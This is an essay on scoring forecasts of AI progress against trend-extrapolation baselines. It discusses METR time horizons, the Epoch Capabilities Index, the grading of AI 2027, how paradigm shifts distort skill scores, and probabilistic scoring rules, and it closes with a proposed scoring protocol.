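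METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate does allow a comparison. Most forecasters expected it to be three hours at the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. From there, the seven-month doubling time that METR made famous gives 2.2 hours at the end of 2026, and the 143-day doubling time gives about five. If the horizon is six hours at the end of the year, as Todd himself forecast, the three-hour forecast will have beaten the slower trend, with a skill of 0.52, but done much worse than the faster one, with a skill of about −12.

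Todd's explanation fits this pattern. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then followed the new one. On a log scale, a forecast halfway between the two has half the old trend's error and a skill of 0.75 against it, but does much worse than the new trend. Forecasting the midpoint was reasonable at the time, and would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

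Todd also admits to misreading the scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as closer to one from 10% to 12%. In log odds, the three gains are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20. A trend baseline on the logistic scale makes this correction automatically.

On revenue, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. As for 2025, the trend's accuracy depends on the starting point. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the leading companies' revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. Another year of that growth gives $82 billion, a worse forecast than the superforecasters'. Starting from the survey's $30.4 billion gives $125 billion, which will be closer than the superforecasters'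 figure if the year ends above $106 billion. Todd's median was $225 billion, which may prove too high.

Some of the worst forecasts can't be compared with a trend. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. Forecasters had no earlier series of partly solved Millennium problems to extend.

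### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with many numerical predictions for the rest of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

A pace of 65% sounds respectable, and for a scenario so much bolder than most forecasts of the time it was. But it isn't a skill score. Let p be the actual pace and f the pace that the old trend implied, both as shares of what the scenario predicted. If progress is roughly a straight line on the chosen scale, then

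S = 1 − ((1 − p) / (f − p))²

At p = 0.65, the old trend beats the scenario whenever f is between 0.30 and 1. If the trend had half the scenario's pace, for example, the scenario's skill is −4.4. With the same trend, the scenario's skill is 0 at p = 0.75, so the July revision could have turned a clear loss for the scenario into a tie.

The scenario's individual predictions vary a lot in accuracy. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best score rose only from 72% to 74.5%. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate, and the scenario's skill against it is about −17. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $18 billion at the end of the year, close to the outcome of about $20 billion. Revenue was $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, so threefold growth would have brought it to $16.5 billion and fourfold growth to $22 billion. The scenario's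 skill is 0.70 against a forecast of threefold growth and −0.22 against one of fourfold growth. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario.

Progress on time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. The first comparison is more informative about the model, but an archived forecast's score should reflect what readers saw. Otherwise, every forecaster could excuse a miss by explaining what the graph should have shown.

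The grade for how much AI speeds up its developers' research is also disputed. The AI Futures Project said in a discussion of the grading that it had set the starting level too high, because a METR study suggesting a lower one hadn't yet come out. The speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what the group had thought it was at the start of the year, so the grade reflects almost none of that year's real progress.

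### Is extrapolation better than intuition?

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better historical record than intuition alone. The 2022 tournament supports this, as do the Cybench forecasters who ignored the trend and the low forecasts for FrontierMath. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) similarly attributes the best AI forecasters' success on capabilities to "taking log-linear graphs seriously". Nardo adds that the method works much worse for politics, which will increasingly shape what happens with AI.

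Extrapolation did worse in other cases. Extending the 2018 trend in training compute failed badly, and a respondent who relied on the S-curve for SWE-bench Verified forecast too high a score. On RE-Bench, human judgement easily beat the statistical forecast. Extrapolation seems the better default when the series is long and consistent, but it helps little with a month-old benchmark. Choosing which trend to extend also takes judgement, and that choice decided most of the comparisons above.

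More elaborate models don't remove the need for judgement. In December 2025, changes to the AI Futures Project's model moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, felt intuitively that this was too slow but mostly deferred to the model. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 his date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had cut the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to four. In November, Lifland and colleagues called the latest AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected". Kokotajlo's intuition may prove more accurate than the model's forecast, but so far only the forecasts have changed.

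### Famous forecasts and surprising benchmarks

Choosing which forecasts to grade can make AI forecasters look reckless or timid. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, one came true and four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Predictions get attention for being extreme, so famous ones will overshoot more often than forecasts in general.

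A list of famous sceptics has the opposite problem. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a widely cited critic who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% that year, from $135 billion to $165 billion. Extending that rate gives $201 billion for 2025, which matches Meta's actual revenue. The trend was much more accurate than the critic, but one prominent sceptic's error doesn't show that sceptics in general would do worse than the trend.

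Forecasters can also select themselves. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 entrants in the 2025 survey. Those are excellent results, but they cover only staff who chose to put their names to their forecasts.

Reviewing only the most surprising benchmarks can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose forecasters make unbiased forecasts for 20 benchmarks, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a reviewer writes only about the four benchmarks where models most exceeded expectations, the forecasts will look about 20 points too low on average. Reviews that concentrate on MATH, FrontierMath and the Mathematical Olympiad run this risk, although the underestimates there are too large and frequent for selection to explain them all.

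The effect on skill is harder to predict. Benchmarks become surprising when progress speeds up, and the trend forecast is then wrong too. Selecting surprising benchmarks therefore favours forecasters who always expect acceleration. They can beat the trend on every selected benchmark and still lose to it on the full set. The 2025 survey avoids this problem because its organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers.

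## What happens to the score if AI advances by paradigm shifts?

A paradigm shift can make one year count for more in a forecaster's skill score than all the other years together. The score then mostly measures whether the forecaster predicted the shift in the right year, whereas over a period without a shift it mostly measures how well they estimated a steady pace. This weakens the test without making it worthless, and the size of the effect depends on how often such shifts happen in AI.

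### A jump and a change of pace

Suppose a capability index rises by 6 points a year. The baseline is a random walk with drift, which forecasts next year's value by adding the average gain of the past four years to the latest value. Then one year the index gains 14 points. The extra 8 points could be a one-off jump, after which the old pace returns, or the start of a lasting pace of 14 points a year.

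| Year | Gain if it was a jump | Baseline's forecast | Error | Gain if the pace changed | Baseline's forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 | −8 | 14 | 6 | −8 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | +2 | 14 | 8 | −6 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | +2 | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | +2 | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | +2 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The jump stays in the window for four years and raises the estimated drift by 2 points. The squared errors add up to 64 + 4 × 4 = 80, and 80% of that total comes from the year of the jump. The unsquared errors sum to zero, so a check for bias would show no bias.

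If the pace has changed, the baseline adjusts by a quarter of the change each year as its window fills with data from the new pace. Its errors are 8, 6, 4 and 2, all in the same direction, and the squared errors sum to 64 + 36 + 16 + 4 = 120.

With a window of m years, a jump of J points adds J²(1 + 1/m) to the baseline's total squared error. A lasting change of Δ points a year in the trend's slope adds Δ²(m + 1)(2m + 1)/(6m).

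| Window | Cost of an 8-point jump | Cost of an 8-point change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 128 | 64 |
| 4 years | 80 | 120 |
| 10 years | 70 | 246 |
| 16 years | 68 | 374 |

Long windows work well when progress jumps but badly when its pace changes. At a lead time of τ years, a jump adds J²(τ + τ²/m) to the expected squared error. This is the earlier formula for ordinary shocks with J in place of K, because a jump in a random walk is a very large shock. A change of pace is more serious because it breaks the assumption that the drift is constant.

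The real index shows both. The next table uses the best ECI score in Epoch AI's list of models at the end of each half-year. The forecast for each gain is the average of the previous two gains.

| Half-year | Best score at the end | Gain | Forecast gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 126.2 | 0 | | |
| First half of 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 | | |
| Second half of 2024 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 1.9 | −10.8 |
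| First half of 2025 | 147.5 | 4.8 | 8.2 | +3.4 |
| Second half of 2025 | 155.1 | 7.6 | 8.8 | +1.2 |
| First half of 2026 | 162.5 | 7.4 | 6.2 | −1.2 |

The persisting trend first underpredicts by a wide margin, then overpredicts twice while the jump is in the window used to estimate the trend. The second half of 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, accounts for 89% of the squared error. Gains also stayed well above their old level afterwards, which fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models started higher and improved faster. The test uses the current version of the index, and most of the scores have intervals several points wide, so it isn't a clean hindcast.

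### Noticing a break and predicting one

After a break in the trend, the baseline extends a growth rate that no longer applies, so a forecaster can beat it without foresight. For example, a forecaster might miss the change of pace in the first table but switch to 14 points a year as soon as one year of data came in. That forecaster would be wrong only in year 1 and would score 1 − 64/120 ≈ 0.47. Reacting quickly is useful, but readers who hear that someone beat the trend through a paradigm shift will probably assume that this person predicted the shift.

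Even reacting quickly is risky, because after one year a one-time jump looks the same as a lasting change of pace. A forecaster who mistakes a jump for a change of pace is 8 points too high in year 2 and scores −0.6, even with perfect forecasts from then on. One who mistakes a change of pace for a jump scores −0.07. As a compromise, the baseline treats a quarter of the surprise as lasting.

The date of a break is uncertain even in hindsight. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024 on the ECI, where progress became 90% faster, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon, where it became 40% faster. The April date is five months before the first reasoning models came out, possibly because a trend line that can change slope but not jump has to bend early to reach the higher level.

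A break in the trend can also occur at one company but not across the field. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model scored 53 on the firm's intelligence index, 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash line. That score only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A baseline for Google's flagship models would have been far too low, but one for the best model from any company would not, because the top score did not jump.

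### One call can decide the score

A forecaster who copies the baseline every year except the year of the 8-point jump, and predicts that jump exactly, is left with only the four overpredictions of 2 and scores 1 − 16/80 = 0.80. If the same forecaster predicts the jump a year too early, the false alarm adds 64 to the baseline's squared error of 80, and the score is 1 − 144/80 = −0.80. The scores differ this much even though both forecasts rest on the same insight and their timing differs by only a year.

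Luck can produce an excellent score. If ten forecasters each pick a different year of a decade for the jump, and it comes in the fourth year, one scores 0.80, five score −0.80 and four score −1.2. A reader who sees only the 0.80 can't tell whether it came from understanding or luck.

Some expected jumps don't happen. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon on the tasks METR used then was 138 minutes. A forecast of eight hours based on those arguments would have scored about −13 against the seven-month doubling trend.

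Large surprises can also hide real skill. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) forecasts world records in speedrunning, the hobby of finishing a video game as fast as possible. Its model beat a forecast of no improvement in almost every case. But if the published errors are root mean squared errors, as seems likely, the model's skill score is only 0.08, because a few big improvements that no method predicted account for most of the squared error. With absolute errors, the score is 0.23. Against a moving average of past improvements, which is closer to a persisting trend, the score is 0.07, a margin that could easily be luck.

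### A quiet test period

If the test period contains no break, forecasters who ignore the possibility of one score better. For example, an index might have ordinary yearly shocks of about 1 point and a 10% chance each year of an 8-point jump, which adds 0.8 points a year on average. Two forecasters know the ordinary growth rate exactly, but only one adds 0.8 points for the jumps. Both make one-year forecasts, which are scored against the four-year baseline.

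| Forecaster | Expected skill with no jump in the test or the window | Expected skill in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores jumps | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Adds 0.8 points a year | −0.31 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who allows for jumps does better in the long run but scores much worse when no jump occurs during the test or the window before it. If each lasts four years, this happens 43% of the time.

A quiet period also provides little evidence about the risk of a break. If the chance of a break were 53% a year, four years would still pass without one about 5% of the time. Four quiet years therefore can't rule out that a break is more likely than not in any given year.

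### When the measure changes its meaning

People forecast training compute mainly because it has predicted capability well. It is a weaker predictor for reasoning models, because their capability also depends on inference compute.

For example, on Epoch AI's list, DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133.1 on the ECI, and DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model but trained R1 further in reasoning. That gain would have taken more than a year at the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, relied on very large-scale pretraining and scores 137.6, below the 141.5 of the much cheaper o3-mini, released the month before.

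If AI advances by a paradigm shift, a forecaster could predict training compute perfectly and still mislead anyone who used the forecast to judge what AI would be able to do. The skill score would not reveal the problem. More years of data would not help either, because the data are accurate but measure something that matters less than it used to.

Capability measures can drift in the same way, as Naam argues is happening with METR's time horizon.

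### Do shifts make the test worthless?

These failures suggest a general argument against scoring AI forecasts by their skill relative to the trend:

1. Much of AI progress comes from a few paradigm shifts.
2. Nobody can predict when the next shift will come or how large it will be.
3. Between shifts, the trend is so steady that forecasters can hardly beat it.
4. A shift supplies most of the squared error in any test that contains one.
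5. The score therefore depends mainly on whether a shift fell within the test and who happened to guess it.
6. So the score doesn't show who will be right about the next shift.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) take a similar view in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They think forecasting AI comes down to whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that only someone who knows the field can judge this.

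The fourth premise follows from arithmetic if shifts are large compared with ordinary shocks. The third is roughly true at short lead times, but at longer ones a forecaster who knows the true drift can beat the trend by a wide margin.

I think the second premise is too strong. In 2018, it was possible to tell from hardware budgets that growth in training compute had to slow. But that was a limit on growth, and limits are easier to foresee than inventions. If shifts are unpredictable, people who claim to foresee them should score about zero or worse over many forecasts. That would be useful to know, even if it didn't identify a good forecaster.

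The conclusion also leaves out what quiet periods can show about a forecaster. Someone who repeatedly scores worse than the trend because they misread a log scale or start from the wrong level will probably make the same mistakes after the next shift. That leaves the first premise, that progress comes mostly from a few large steps. People commonly give two arguments that this isn't a problem.

### Can many small breakthroughs make a smooth trend?

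One reply is that the trend already consists of so many breakthroughs that they average out. If breakthroughs of equal size arrive at random, λ a year on average, yearly progress typically varies by a fraction 1/√λ of its mean. That is 10% with 100 breakthroughs a year, which makes the trend look smooth, but 50% with four a year.

Breakthroughs also differ in size, which makes smoothing harder. If the logarithms of their sizes have a standard deviation of σ, the variation becomes

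√(e^(σ²) / λ)

Erdil and Sevilla found that improvements on machine-learning benchmarks vary around their trend with a σ of about 1. Using that value raises the two figures to 16% and 82%. The reply still works with 100 breakthroughs a year but clearly fails with four.

Some evidence suggests that the number is large. Air Street Press' *AI progress, after 2025* cites an account from inside Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3 improved through the work of hundreds of people rather than one leap in its architecture. Erdil and Sevilla also ruled out a simple model in which researchers try things at a constant rate until one works. In that model, each wait for a new record would be about 2.7 times as long as the last, but in their data the waits stayed constant or grew slowly.

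Small breakthroughs that average out can explain the smooth stretches in the ECI, but its largest step was too big to average out. The index has risen fairly smoothly since the start of 2025, with half-yearly gains of 4.8, 7.6 and 7.4 points, but 35% of all its progress between mid-2023 and mid-2026 came in the second half of 2024. The averaging also assumes that breakthroughs are independent, whereas training models to reason improved their mathematics, science and programming at the same time.

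### Do historical errors already include the breaks?

The other reply comes from Farmer and Lafond, whose forecast errors for 53 technologies include the effects of several breaks. If those breaks have already widened the error bars, a new one should not be very surprising.

This relies on their key assumption that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own drift and volatility. We can check roughly whether the reasoning shift fits. A time horizon growing 3.4-fold a year has a log growth rate of ln 3.4 ≈ 1.22. At that rate, their fitted line between volatility and improvement gives a typical yearly shock of about 0.95, or a factor of 2.6. When growth rose to 6.9-fold a year, the log growth rate rose by ln 6.9 − ln 3.4 ≈ 0.71, which is smaller than one typical shock.

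But the extra growth recurs every year, so it adds up to 3.5 over five years. With a five-year window, the expected error at that lead time is 0.95 × √10 ≈ 3.0, so even then the break is only slightly larger than an ordinary error.

The reply passes this check, but an expected error of 3.0 is a factor of 20. A forecast with error bars that wide describes the uncertainty correctly but is not much use for planning. The calculation also extends a rule about unit costs to a different kind of measure, which has grown faster than even the cost of DNA sequencing fell.

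More importantly, the reply justifies the baseline's error bars but not the skill score. A few breaks have little effect on an average over 53 technologies. AI has only a handful of related series, most of which broke at the same time, so a score computed from them still depends on that one event.

### How often does technology leap?

The research group AI Impacts searched for sudden leaps in 37 technological trends. Grace (2020) reports that ten events each clearly added more than a century of progress on the previous trend. Five more each added between ten and a hundred years of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts a total of 53 events that were smaller than the top ten or less certain.

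Large leaps do happen, but the group was searching for them, so ten huge leaps in 37 trends is probably a higher rate than in technology generally. Measuring a leap in years of earlier progress also makes it look bigger when that progress was slow. Growth of 1% a year takes a century to multiply a quantity by 2.7, while training compute growing fivefold a year increases by that factor in about seven months.

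On the same measure, the reasoning shift looks small. OpenAI's o1 scored 12.7 points higher on the ECI than the best model six months earlier. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 2.1 years, so o1 came about 1.6 years early. At the slower pace of about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and mid-2024, it came 3.7 years early. Both figures are well below the ten-year mark, so a shift that is modest by historical standards can still account for 89% of the baseline's squared error.

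Erdil and Sevilla drew their estimate from 1,552 record improvements on 435 AI benchmarks up to November 2021. Their model implies that about one improvement in 50 is ten times the size of recent ones. Their longest series has 13 improvements, so roughly a quarter of series that long would contain such a leap. They conclude that sudden large improvements are rare but possible.

They also found that successive improvements on a benchmark tend to shrink, and that the fourth is about half the size of the first on the log-odds scale. A forecaster who knew this could beat a straight trend line without predicting a paradigm shift.

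Erdil and Sevilla have much less evidence on lasting breaks. Among 25 speedrunning series with at least 50 records each, only a few had a visible break in trend and none seemed to have two. They decided this was too little data to test any model of breaks. Their benchmark data also ends almost three years before the first reasoning models.

### Progress as overlapping S-curves

Ge and colleagues offer a more detailed picture, in which each technology improves quickly and then levels off. They model a model's time horizon as

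horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and reasoning counts as zero for models without it. γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes.

A series of such curves can look like steady exponential growth. If each new technology eventually makes time horizons ten times as long, and a new one arrives every two years, time horizons grow about 3.2-fold a year on average. Extending the trend then means assuming that the next technology will arrive on time.

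Ge and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simplified case, in which capability is the product of k identical S-curves whose midpoints are a time α apart. Capability first grows exponentially. Between the first and last midpoints, at time x, it is roughly

exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

After the last midpoint, the modelled capability can't grow by more than a factor of four. The logarithm of the middle formula grows at a rate of k − x/α, which falls steadily, so the curves can slow progress but never speed it up. This counts against the simplified case, because growth in time horizons sped up in 2024. The full model can reproduce the speed-up because reasoning enters through the factor "1 + γ₂ × reasoning" and so has little effect at first, but the proof leaves that term out.

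Ge and colleagues fitted several curves to METR's results for 15 leading models up to November 2025. With time horizons measured in minutes, a single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. This is weak evidence for a plateau because all the errors are in-sample, plain minutes give the newest models nearly all the weight, and METR had fitted its line to logarithms. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and they present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

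Their curves can be tested against later models. The single S-curve reached its midpoint, which is half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. METR's figures at the time were 94 minutes for o3 in April and 138 for GPT-5 in August, so the curve must have passed through roughly 115 minutes in June, which implies a ceiling just under four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, exceeded that ceiling in November 2025 with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. By November 2026 the best models were at about 40 hours, ten times the ceiling.

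The two-part model did better, but not well. It put the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, and it stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when the exponential was at roughly five hours. If we read the plateau as five hours in November 2026, the model's skill against the seven-month trend is about −0.64. Both forecasts were much too low, and they had diverged for only a few months.

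Other measures show no plateau yet. The best ECI score rose about as much in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. No model had beaten June's record by the start of August, but an earlier record had lasted three and a half months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes models that do a full day of professional software work and improve faster than anyone can measure. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still described progress as rapid.

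Ge and colleagues could answer that they predicted a plateau only if no new breakthrough came, and one did come. Perhaps AI's growing role in AI research is a third S-curve. But if any continued growth counts as proof of another breakthrough, no outcome could contradict the model. Their broader warning that smooth past growth doesn't guarantee the next breakthrough still holds, even though the predicted plateau didn't happen.

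### Google's steady index and Anthropic's faster one

If AI is now speeding up its own development, that could be the next paradigm shift. Evidence from two leading labs conflicts on whether this is happening.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI is automating some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

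This is evidence that progress inside one lab can be smooth while its public releases come in steps. A lab can include models it never releases in its index, whereas Artificial Analysis has to wait for launches. But outsiders can't recalculate Google's index, and a company that attributes an above-trend score to higher spending has already judged what counts as a break in the trend.

METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the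 acceleration.

The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A forecast that the pace would double scores much better than the old trend if the true figure is 1.9, but worse if it is 1.4.

Google's position is also less settled than its report suggests. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true. If older methods are running out, AI's help may be keeping the index on its previous trend, and a shift of that kind would not be visible in the index.

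## How can forecasts be scored fairly when the trend may break?

The fairest approach is to ask forecasters for probabilities, so that they get credit for thinking a break likely even if they can't name the year. The baseline should also include probabilities for whether a break occurs and how large it is. Baselines that adapt quickly, and separate scores for breaks and ordinary growth, solve other parts of the problem. Each of these methods has drawbacks, and none provides much evidence when the test period contains only one break.

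### A baseline that gives probabilities

For the index that normally rises 6 points a year, a probabilistic baseline might be a bell curve for next year's gain, centred on 6 points with a standard deviation of 1. If the trend breaks, the curve is instead centred on 14 points with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose two forecasters agree on both curves, but one puts the chance of a break at 20% and the other at 2%.

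The logarithmic score is

−ln f(x)

where f(x) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome x. The formula for the CRPS, the score that Metaculus used for numerical questions, is

∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ x])² dz

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than z, and the bracket equals 1 for every z at or above the outcome and 0 below it. Lower is better for both. The table includes a third forecaster who ignores breaks altogether.

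| Chance given to a break | Log score if the gain is 6 | Log score if the gain is 14 | CRPS if the gain is 6 | CRPS if the gain is 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.14 | 3.63 | 0.53 | 5.17 |
| 2% | 0.94 | 5.93 | 0.24 | 7.19 |
| 0% | 0.92 | 32.9 | 0.23 | 7.44 |

The log score depends only on how much probability a forecast gave to what happened, so the third forecaster scores very poorly. The CRPS depends on how far the forecast's probability lies from the outcome. Most of the probability in the last two forecasts was about 8 points too low, so their CRPS scores are similar.

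The two rules can also rank the forecasters differently. Over a decade with nine ordinary years and one break, the 20% forecaster does better than the 2% forecaster on the log score (13.9 to 14.4, where lower is better) but worse on the CRPS (9.9 to 9.4). In the long run, the 20% forecaster does better on the log score if breaks come in more than about 8% of years, and on the CRPS if they come in more than 11%. The log score suits a reader who mainly fears being unprepared for a break. The CRPS is safer when the measured outcome is uncertain, because one measurement error can't ruin the score.

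Both rules are proper, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Converting the scores into skill scores can remove this property. Suppose the baseline gives a break a 2% chance, and the scorer calculates a skill score for each year from squared probability errors, then averages the years. In a calm year the baseline's squared error is only 0.0004, so dividing by it heavily penalizes forecasters who gave a break a higher chance. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% would get the best expected score by reporting 0.01%. Adding up the errors over many years before dividing removes most of this incentive. Log scores can be negative, so it is better to subtract them than to divide them.

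Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 shows why the baseline needs a spread too. Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. If the outcome is 40 hours, a bell curve fitted to those figures on a log scale has a CRPS of 0.30. The old trend's prediction of 19 hours, without a spread, scores 0.74, which gives Cotra a skill of 0.59. If the trend gets the same spread as Cotra's forecast, it scores 0.47 and Cotra's skill falls to 0.35. The difference of 0.24 comes from including uncertainty in the forecast, which can be done for any baseline.

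The weak point of a probabilistic baseline is the probability it assigns to a break in the trend. One break in four years is consistent with a yearly chance anywhere from 0.6% to 81%, so the data hardly constrain it. A scorer could publish results for baselines that assume yearly chances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and trust only conclusions that hold for all three.

### Baselines that adapt after a break

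Economists have worked on forecasting after breaks for decades. Castle, Clements and Hendry argue that when there are no breaks, other supposed causes of forecast failure, such as a badly specified model, do relatively little harm. They describe two kinds of partial remedy. A forecaster can use a method that recovers automatically after a break, or can look for information about a break while it is happening.

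Clements and Hendry, in *Forecasting with Breaks*, distinguish breaks that happen before a forecast from those that happen after it. Automatic methods help only with the first kind. This makes them attractive baselines, because a forecaster can't beat them just by noticing a break that has already happened, but still gets full credit for predicting a future break.

The simplest such method assumes that the next gain will equal the latest one:

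ŷ_{t+1} = y_t + (y_t − y_{t−1})

This is a random walk with drift and a window of one period. Another is the intercept correction, which keeps the existing model but adds its latest error to the next forecast. For a fitted trend line, this correction restarts the line from the latest observation.

Adapting quickly to a break makes forecasts noisier. Clements and Hendry (1996) found that intercept corrections may reduce bias only by increasing the variance of the errors. If the drift is constant and yearly shocks are independent, the latest-gain method has 1.9 times the squared error of a sixteen-year window one year ahead, and 4.6 times five years ahead. One-off disturbances are another hazard, which Castle and Clements analyse in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, along with measurement errors and other problems.

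The ECI's half-yearly gains since mid-2023 (0, 3.8, 12.7, 4.8, 7.6 and 7.4 points) show the effect. The table sums each baseline's squared errors on the last four gains.

| Baseline | Second half of 2024 | Next three half-years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest gain | 79.2 | 70.3 | 149.5 |
| Average of the last two gains | 116.6 | 14.7 | 131.3 |
| Average of all gains so far | 116.6 | 8.3 | 124.9 |

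The baseline that assumed the fastest growth did worst. It assumed the pace of the late 2024 jump would continue and predicted another 12.7 points, but the index rose by only 4.8. If the index had risen by 12.7 again, this baseline would easily have been the most accurate.

One compromise is to change the baseline only after a second surprise. In the earlier example, an index that had been gaining 6 points a year started gaining 14, and a four-year window produced a total squared error of 120. If the baseline instead switches to the average of the last two gains after missing by more than 4 points in the same direction twice in a row, the total falls to 100. If the 14-point gain was a one-off jump, the rule never triggers and the total stays at 80. The drawback is a two-year delay, during which a forecaster who notices the change can still beat the baseline without having predicted it.

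### Separate scores for breaks and for growth

A scorer can also assess breaks and growth separately, using the Brier score for whether the forecaster saw the break coming and an ordinary skill score for how well they predicted growth within each regime (a stretch between breaks).

Over the decade with one break, the 20% forecaster has a Brier score of 0.100 and the 2% forecaster 0.096. A forecaster who said 10% every year would have scored 0.090. These differences are too small to tell the forecasters apart quickly. Even if the true chance of a break were 20% each year, it would take about 80 yearly forecasts for the expected gap between the first two forecasters to reach twice its standard error. Using several series at once helps less than it seems to, because AI measures tend to break together.

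A different problem with the growth score is that someone has to decide where each regime begins. Epoch AI's analyses of the ECI use three different dates. Its *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard showed in December 2025 that capabilities had grown faster since the start of 2024, at 15.5 points a year. Another analysis puts the change in April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. A third counts from the first reasoning models in September 2024. All three are reasonable descriptions of the past, but a scorer who can choose among them afterwards can pick the one that gives the result they want.

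Imagine a forecaster who predicted a gain of 8 points in every half-year from mid-2024, scored against the average of the last two gains.

| Half-years left out as "the break" | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Second half of 2024 | 0.27 |
| Second half of 2024 and first half of 2025 | 0.81 |

The choice of which periods to leave out can change the score even though the forecasts stay the same. Leaving out the jump removes the forecaster's biggest win, and leaving out the half-year after it removes the biggest miss. Excluding breaks is also circular if "break" just means a period when the trend failed, because the remaining periods are then ones in which the trend did well.

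A mechanical rule fixed in advance avoids this. For example, scorers could declare a break when two half-yearly gains in a row are both more than twice the earlier average, or both less than half of it. If the earlier average is that of the two gains before the jump, they would have declared a break at the end of June 2025, nine months after the first reasoning models came out. The second gain was 4.8 points, narrowly above the threshold of 3.8. Such a rule will be late and sometimes wrong, but it applies equally to all forecasters. Growth forecasts made before the declaration should stay in the old regime's score, since nobody knew then that it had ended.

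### A protocol for the Epoch Capabilities Index

The table fixes all these choices in advance for the ECI, in a protocol that someone could publish at the end of December 2026.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Gain in the best score from 31 December 2026 to the target date |
| Data | Epoch AI's file, archived on 31 December; each outcome comes from the file 60 days after the target date |
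| Baseline | Random walk with drift, using all half-yearly gains since mid-2023 |
| Scale | Index points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |
| Lead times | Six months, one year and two years |
| Scoring rule | CRPS, added up over all forecasts before calculating skill |
| If the index ends | Forecasts for later dates don't count |

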